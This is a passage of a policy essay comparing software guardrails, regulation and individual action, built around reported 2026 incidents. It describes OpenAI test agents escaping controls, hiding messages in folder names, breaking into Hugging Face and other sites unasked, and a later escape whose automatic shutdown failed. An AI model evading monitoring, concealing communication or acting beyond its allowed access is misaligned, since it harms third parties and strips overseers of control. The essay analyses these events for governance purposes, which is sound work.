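| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody died or was injured |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

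The agents got around OpenAI's controls and once hid messages in folder names. ExploitGym tested hacking and wasn't designed to make models deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. OpenAI could reasonably reply that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception. It would have a harder time arguing that the incident showed no increase in catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company unasked is decent evidence that a similar model could one day do a billion dollars of damage, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

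SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so the state could in principle act on a broken commitment even when it can't demand an incident report. But OpenAI has two frameworks. It wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it sets much the same threshold for a catastrophe. The commitment to pause development when a model reaches "Critical" capability is in the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as going beyond the law in places. If only the newer framework counts under SB 53, the state probably couldn't fine OpenAI for breaking that commitment.

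If SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face incident, it would have made little difference to how soon the public heard about it. The law allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, which would have given OpenAI until early August, and the company went public within two days. Other cases better support a wider law. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the authorities heard of it only in September, TechSpot reports. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. When reporting is voluntary, a company can be open about an incident its victim has already made public and slower to disclose others.

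### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded SB 53's computing threshold. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against unauthorised access, and the ability to promptly shut down training and every copy of the model under its control. From 2026, it would also have needed an annual outside audit.

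The bill's definition of an incident was much broader than SB 53's. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such events included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the model's controls. July's incident fits both descriptions well. The 72 hours would have started once the company had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That rule would give a company a strong reason to get an observation like the one in late May to someone who can judge it.

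SB 1047 alone probably wouldn't have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI could stop the agents once it found them, so requiring a shutdown capability would have added little. That requirement would have been more relevant in September, when staff knew of the escape within 18 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047, and the events of 2026 support him more on reporting than on prevention.

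LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Newsom's September order as a revival of parts of the bill he vetoed, amid alarm over rogue AI. In the order, he convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, told agencies to speed up the two new laws on AI auditors, and asked how companies and the state could make sure that dangerous models can be shut down. The order did not change OpenAI's legal duties.

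The November recommendations would change those duties. Governor of California lists wider incident reporting, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, and verified shutdown protocols. Verification might have caught the fault that let September's run continue if it had included a realistic trial. The proposed state power to order a shutdown would have been useless in July, because neither California nor OpenAI had noticed that there was anything to stop. It would matter more if a company knew its model was loose and refused to stop it.

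### Who noticed and who spoke

The OpenAI team that saw the messages in late May could have prevented the whole incident, but the people who handled the crash on 5 July weren't told about them. They repaired the service, wiped the message board as a side effect and restarted the tests. In 2025, by contrast, the decision-makers heard testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update before launching it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

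Hugging Face's staff published their account before they knew which model had attacked them, and they reported the intrusion to law enforcement. This probably helped OpenAI make the connection four days later. It also gave OpenAI a practical reason to come forward, since investigators were already looking for the attacker.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's full report. Transluce, another research group, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September, and the department said it had found no evidence that its systems were affected. KSL reported that by 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

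### Which steps the incident caused

OpenAI's staff and critics, and several governments, did a great deal in the months after July, but the incident didn't cause all of it.

| Later step | Link to the July incident |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt to research work with code and internet tools, July | Clear. OpenAI stopped the work immediately afterwards. |
| Two-week training pause and wider monitoring, August | Partial. OpenAI also cited its Astra model. |
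| Senate investigation of OpenAI | Clear. TechSpot reports that the incident prompted it. |
| Work in Congress on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, August | Partial. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents too. |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Uncertain. Employees published the letter a week after the disclosure, but it mainly concerns automated AI research. |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Indirect. The escape on 20 September caused it. |
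| Newsom's order and the November proposals | Partial. The state was responding to a series of incidents. |
| OpenAI's halt system | Uncertain. OpenAI justifies it by the growing power of its models. |
| White House Accord, September | None documented. It came after the incident. |

The August pause is the hardest to classify. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Eight days later, the company wrote in its own report that it was strengthening safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) had announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and its Preparedness Framework called for a pause at that level.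 Astra might therefore have led to an August pause even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face, but it can't explain the earlier halt in July.

Lawmakers also seem to have started work on the Kill Switch bill before the disclosures. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes them as "stepping up efforts" to introduce it. The incident's effect on OpenAI's lobbying is easier to document. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI cited its investigation of the incident as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards and urged governments to set security requirements for frontier developers.

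### What each lever could do alone

Only a technical measure could have stopped the agents on the weekend of 11 July. They moved from one Hugging Face server to many within two days, before either company had responded. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, but that person would still need software to contain thousands of automated actions.

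Software also raised the alert on 19 July, but people decided how to respond. California read its law as not requiring OpenAI to report anything. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, the Senate would have had much less to investigate, and Newsom would have had a weaker case for his order.

Regulation contributed least during the incident and had produced mostly inquiries and proposals by December. But only regulation can make an unwilling developer spend computing power on monitoring or wait while someone tests its shutdown procedure. OpenAI can drop its new rules whenever it chooses, and they don't apply to Anthropic or Meta, which reported incidents of their own that summer. If California turns the November proposals into law, every developer they cover will have to get its shutdown procedure verified, even if none of its models has ever escaped.

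## Which of the three matters most

An engineer might blame OpenAI's containment failure on the missing monitors, a lawyer on the narrow wording of SB 53, and a manager on the team that saw the agents' messages in May without alerting the right colleagues. Each would have a point. But someone with a year or a few million dollars to spend has to choose between software guardrails, legal regulation and individual action. For that choice, the most important of the three is the one where extra effort does the most good, which may not be the one that has done the most so far.

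### No rule without a measurement

In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Jacob Steinhardt of the research group Transluce argues for technical work on the grounds that governments can't regulate what nobody can measure. Oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. The EU then required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels, and operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. American fuel-economy rules similarly depended on a machine that simulates road resistance, which let regulators repeat a test and get the same result.

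AI regulators lack most of the equivalent instruments. The EU AI Act requires frontier developers to use standardised, up-to-date methods of evaluation, but without a shared set of tests, each developer largely decides how to measure its own product. Good tests are also expensive, and METR often spends person-months on one set. Steinhardt wants to make them cheap, and he wants tools that let outsiders check a company's claims without learning its secrets, such as cryptographic proofs about how it trained a model.

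Legislators who write rules before the technology is ready may require something that doesn't exist. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, gives the example of watermarks, hidden marks meant to identify AI-generated content. Policymakers promoted them while it was still unclear how well they could work.

A legislature could regulate AI without knowing how to build a safe model, because a law can require developers to show that their models are safe. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that developers should have to demonstrate this rigorously to regulators. Drug regulation works in roughly this way. Regulators don't know how to make a new medicine, but they can refuse to approve one without good trials.

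But somebody still has to judge the demonstration, and the safety case for OpenAI's September run contained a false assumption that nobody caught in time. Without reliable tests, Russell's rule would either let dangerous models through or block every model. People who think frontier models could kill millions might accept a temporary block, but those who expect the models to cure diseases will want reliable tests before the rule takes effect.

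A second reply is that companies don't always use the knowledge they have, as FAR.AI found when it compared their safeguards. Steinhardt largely concedes this, writing that safety work inside a company depends on its leaders' priorities, which commercial pressure and racing ultimately dictate. He proposes building the instruments that regulators and customers need, which supports the case for technical work but not the claim that technical work is enough.

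### Companies that won't volunteer

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the godfather of AI, puts law first. He told the BBC in December 2024 that only government regulation could force the big companies to do more safety research, Common Dreams reported. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. His argument for regulation applies even to well-meaning companies, which may cut corners if they expect a rival to do so, as the two-company racing game showed.

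According to CTV News' *AI regulation a start, needs to have teeth*, Hinton also thinks companies should have to put a lot of work into investigating how AI systems might try to escape control. This partly answers the complaint that no law can require what nobody knows how to build. A law can require a company to work on an unsolved problem, and an auditor can check how many people and computers the company assigned to it.

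Some people would leave steering AI to the market because they think competition encourages responsible development. *Radical Optionality* grants that this view has some merit, but warns that waiting for more certainty about AI carries its own risks.

In *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, White reported several objections that American officials made to binding rules on 16 September 2026. David Sacks called the warnings of extinction a "hoax" and said that existing regulations already make AI companies responsible for harmful tools. Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop, or build a defence against it, and he rejected a "one-world governance structure". Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that any Senate bill on AI would have to pass through, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China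 to copy American limits. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reported critics' more general worry that regulation could stifle innovation.

Sacks is right that old laws apply, but liability mostly takes effect after the harm is done. Vance overlooks the pressure to race when he advises stopping. Guthrie's objection is more serious. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to pause the most dangerous development and create a federal AI agency, replied that the goal should be to end this arms race rather than win it. He may be right, but his reply leaves open what Congress should do if China refuses to end it.

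The objection applies to some rules much more than others. The United States could lose its lead through a long pause, but having to report an escaped model within 72 hours would barely affect that lead. China also regulates AI. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology in 2024, Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy in Munich, listed it among the countries that had put rules on AI into binding law.

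The industry is also divided. White quotes Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, as saying that knowing the rules helps businesses. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants whoever is responsible for a cyberattack to be held accountable, even if an AI agent carried it out. Otherwise, he expects everyone's agents to attack everyone else's.

### The people who apply the rules

New York's hiring law is harder for law-first advocates to explain, because it was binding and carried fines but had little visible effect. Gasser argues more generally that the skills of the people who carry out policies often matter as much as the policies themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, likewise think the biggest obstacle to regulation within a country tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. Software guardrails depend on people in the same way,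 as the extra round of rewriting in Anthropic's training showed.

Gasser and the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger go further and argue that the design of a limit on people's decisions matters more than whether it is technical or social. (They call all such limits "guardrails", a broader use of the word than in this report.) In their view, a good limit should empower individuals, be rooted in society and encourage learning. Their model is a roadside barrier, which shows drivers where the edge is but doesn't enclose them.

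Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger open with a mid-air collision over the German town of Überlingen in July 2002. An air traffic controller saw two planes converging and told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Moments later, the planes' automatic warning systems instructed the Russian crew to climb and the crew of the other plane, a freighter, to descend. The Russian crew's training hadn't made clear which instruction to follow. They obeyed the controller while the freighter's crew followed its warning system, so both planes descended and collided, killing everyone on board. Pilots must now follow the warning system, but Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger consider always deferring to machines a deeply flawed strategy.

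A filter designed on their principles would leave the user with some choices. When Fable 5's classifier flags a question about flu, passing the question to a weaker model leaves the user more choice than refusing to answer. Telling the user why the question was flagged and letting them appeal would also help the developer learn which alarms are false. For laws, Gasser recommends "tentative governance", meaning rules that officials can easily update or withdraw, along with controlled experiments where companies can test new uses under relaxed rules.

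This advice is good where the person deciding bears most of the risk, as when a driver climbs over a roadside barrier, but poor where one person can endanger thousands. A filter on pathogen design should be as hard to bypass as engineers can make it. Rules that are easy to change are also easier for lobbyists to weaken, as the EU's delays to its duties for high-risk AI systems suggest.

The broader objection to ranking individual action first is that people are replaceable. If anyone in the job would have approved the same launch, training better employees won't help much unless something about the job also changes.

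### When competition decides

In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that braking too readily would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

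The guardrail existed, and the engineers knew how to use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structure, meaning the incentives and rivalries that surround a decision. People who think in terms of accidents or misuse look for a more careful engineer or a villain to stop. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow off.

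Technology can also change the structure itself. According to one disputed account of the First World War, railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed them towards war even though the trains ran as intended. AI might have a similar effect if it makes hidden nuclear missiles easier to find. A country that feared losing its missiles could then be tempted to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system failed and nobody misused one.

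Allan Dafoe has also defended a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops with its own momentum and shapes society more than people choose it to. He attributes this to military and economic competition. States and companies that reject a useful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, so adoption spreads whether or not most people want it. Milner and Solstad support part of this in *Technological Change and the International System*, where they argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition between states therefore speeds adoption.

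The three levers would matter little if competition determined every outcome, but Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending above all on the scale they look at. Over decades and across the whole world, competition probably does ensure that somebody builds highly capable AI agents. But it didn't make OpenAI test its agents in July without the monitors it already used elsewhere. The company made that decision itself and reversed it within weeks, while still competing with the same rivals.

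Structures can also change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Within countries, they note, legislatures and courts often change incentives through regulation and liability. The structural argument therefore supports laws and treaties, and mainly counts against the view that one careful company or engineer is enough. Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, describes his aim as finding "levers for avoiding the risks", which suggests he thinks such levers exist.

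### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put less effort into controlling models and more into protecting attackers' targets. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. The criminal asks a model to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful by itself, and the model has no way to distinguish fraud from marketing. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen orders for them.

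Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and contrast it with "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can have powerful AI. They object to nonproliferation mainly because it makes everything depend on one barrier. If a company's weights leak, or somebody finds a cheaper way to train powerful models, the barrier fails for everyone at once, and a society that relied on it will have neglected its other defences.

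*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, calls an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The order that took Fable 5 offline a month later had all three features. The paper accepts that holding a model back can give defenders time, but expects it to gain them at most a few months because open-weight models follow closely behind.

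The weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's plan is that it needs a competent government. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies would all have to improve their defences, with money and coordination from legislatures and many departments. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States has been bad at this and that policy for resilience has been underwhelming so far. A president can order one company to withdraw a model much faster than anyone can get thousands of hospitals to install their updates.

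Derek Thompson raises a deeper doubt in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He admires their first essay but asks what happens if AI starts building better AI. He writes that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. These objections have grown stronger since METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI doing part of the work.

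The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a badly behaved system would fail in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did fail in such a setting, but they attacked another company from inside it. However, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and investigated it with an open-weight model, the kind of widely available defensive AI that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

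A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. For example, the argument gives no reason to oppose the EU's ban on nudification apps.

### Rules nobody voted for

The people a guardrail affects may never have agreed to it, even if it works perfectly. Ződi and Bódig explain that in a modern state, unlike code, lawmaking is itself subject to rules. A statute has to fit the constitution, and people can challenge it in court. Law also depends on widespread cooperation, since officials couldn't enforce traffic rules if most drivers rejected them. A company, by contrast, can tighten a classifier overnight without a vote or a hearing, and the classifier works equally well on people who think it unjust.

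The legal scholar William Lucy, whose work Ződi and Bódig discuss, adds that law usually judges everyone by the same general standards, whereas code can treat each person differently. Lucy even spoke of the "death of law". Ződi and Bódig think this exaggerates how new the situation is, and see a practical problem of balancing different ways of controlling behaviour.

When the issue is a chatbot's tone, a developer can fairly answer that users agreed to its terms and can go elsewhere. That answer is weak for a job applicant, who never chose the employer's software, or for a biologist when the leading models all block the same question. Public consultation and Kolt and colleagues' proposal to train models on law would help somewhat, but the company would still decide what to adopt.

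Governments can also lack consent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say many scholars opposed California's SB 1047 for this reason. But if legislators had to wait until every reasonable person agreed about a danger, they could never act against an uncertain one. Opponents of a law at least have a way to repeal it. This doesn't show that law is more effective than code, but where both would work about equally well, it is a good reason to prefer that a legislature set the limit and engineers carry it out.

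### Backups and chains

Which of the three matters most depends on how they combine, and much of the disagreement comes from treating it as a single question. Suppose, for illustration, that guardrails work against some danger 90% of the time, regulation 50% and individual action 20%, each independently of the others. For another danger, the order might be different.

If the levers are backups, the harm occurs only if all three fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4% of the time. If they form a chain, a good result needs all three to succeed, which happens 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9% of the time. The table shows the effect of raising one lever's chance of success by five percentage points.

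| | Backups: chance of harm | Chain: chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 4% | 9% |
| Strongest lever, from 90% to 95% | 2% | 9.5% |
| Middle lever, from 50% to 55% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Weakest lever, from 20% to 25% | 3.75% | 11.25% |

If the levers act as backups, it is best to improve the strongest. Raising it from 90% to 95% removes half of its failures, while raising the weakest from 20% to 25% removes only a sixteenth. The first improvement may be harder, but it does eight times as much good, so it is still the better choice unless it takes more than eight times the effort. If the levers form a chain, it is best to improve the weakest, because the same five points add a quarter to its successes but only an eighteenth to the strongest lever's.

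When a stranger wants a chatbot's help to make a pathogen, software guardrails, regulation and individual action mostly serve as backups for one another. The model's filter may block the question, a screening law may stop the order for genetic material, or a supplier's employee may become suspicious and call the police. Any one of these could be enough, so a developer with a good filter has reason to keep improving it.

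New York's audits could work only if somebody knew how to measure bias, the law required the measurement, and employers and officials carried it out. A more precise measure of bias would have achieved almost nothing while most complaints were misdirected. Bringing benefits to people often depends on all three too. A tool that reads scans helps patients only if it is accurate, the law allows its use, and doctors use it.

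Any one of the three can depend on several steps that all have to work. In September, OpenAI's monitoring worked but its automatic shutdown failed, so faster detection would hardly have helped. Regulation depends on legislators, inspectors, courts and the company's staff. If each of these four steps works two times in three, the whole law works only about 20% of the time. This may be why people who study enforcement see law as much weaker than people who read statutes do.

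The levers also aren't independent. Suppose that one time in ten, pressure to beat a rival disables all three at once: the company skips the filter, lobbyists have weakened the law, and employees keep quiet. The chance of harm with backups then rises from 4% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 13.6%. Making the strongest lever perfect the rest of the time would reduce this only to 10%. A structural change that halved the chance of such pressure would reduce it to 8.8%. Resilience, in the form of an outside defence that works half the time and doesn't depend on the developer, such as a hospital's own security, would reduce it to 6.8%. In this example, putting structure or resilience first works better than perfecting the strongest lever, even though neither directly improves any of the three.

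The three approaches can also interfere with one another. Over Überlingen, the air traffic controller and the collision warning system gave conflicting instructions. Similarly, the filters that serve as guardrails on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators, who were trying to limit the damage. A backup is useful only if everyone knows which instruction to follow when two conflict.

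### Why organisations drop AI systems

Nobody has measured such percentages for real AI systems. The closest comparative evidence concerns why organisations stop using or building them. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation abandoned the system. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 projects their organisations had abandoned. A case could have several causes.

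| Reason | Public incidents (91) | Practitioners' abandoned projects (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff, experts or the public | 45 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems, such as bad data or poor performance | 23 | 11 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 10 | 8 |
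| Lack of money, time, computing power or expertise | 4 | 6 |

Chappidi and Singh's survey totals include five projects, left out of the table, that practitioners thought their organisations should have dropped but didn't. A few of their incident counts vary within the study, most of all the count for organisational problems, which is 3 in one place and 10 in another.

The two columns differ so much mainly because of where the cases came from. People add a system to an incident database when it has caused a scandal, and 85% of the 91 systems were already in use. Many of the practitioners' projects ended before release, because the data was unusable or it was cheaper to buy a product. Twelve projects from people recruited through professional networks can't show how common each reason is in general. Still, many AI projects probably stop because they don't work, and the public cases are not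 good evidence that ethics and law stop most of them.

Public pressure appears more often than law in both columns, which gives some support to the people-first view. But the reasons overlap. A campaign against a biased hiring tool worries a company more if discrimination is illegal, and an ethical concern has no effect until somebody raises it. Decisions credited to ethics can also be made for financial reasons. According to Chappidi and Singh, critics accused Stanford's language model Alpaca of spreading misinformation, but when the university took the model down, its spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

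Abandonment isn't always good, since some of these systems might have helped people. It also often doesn't last. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the organisation had brought the system back. After the crash in Arizona, Uber suspended its cars there but went on to operate in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video-surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Few of the practitioners reported any formal process for deciding whether to build a system. One had warned a client about a model's false statements, but the client preferred to try AI first.

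Opinion surveys measure what people want rather than what works. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found mainly through the programmes of AI conferences. Asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts said "not far enough". Yet 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Similar shares, 59% and 55%, had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

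These questions didn't make anyone choose between laws, technical safeguards and better conduct by companies, so the answers can't be used to rank the three. The survey also predates the events of 2026. But the figures imply that at least a fifth of the public feared too little regulation and also doubted that the government could regulate well. They may reasonably have preferred a poor regulator to relying on companies they trusted just as little.
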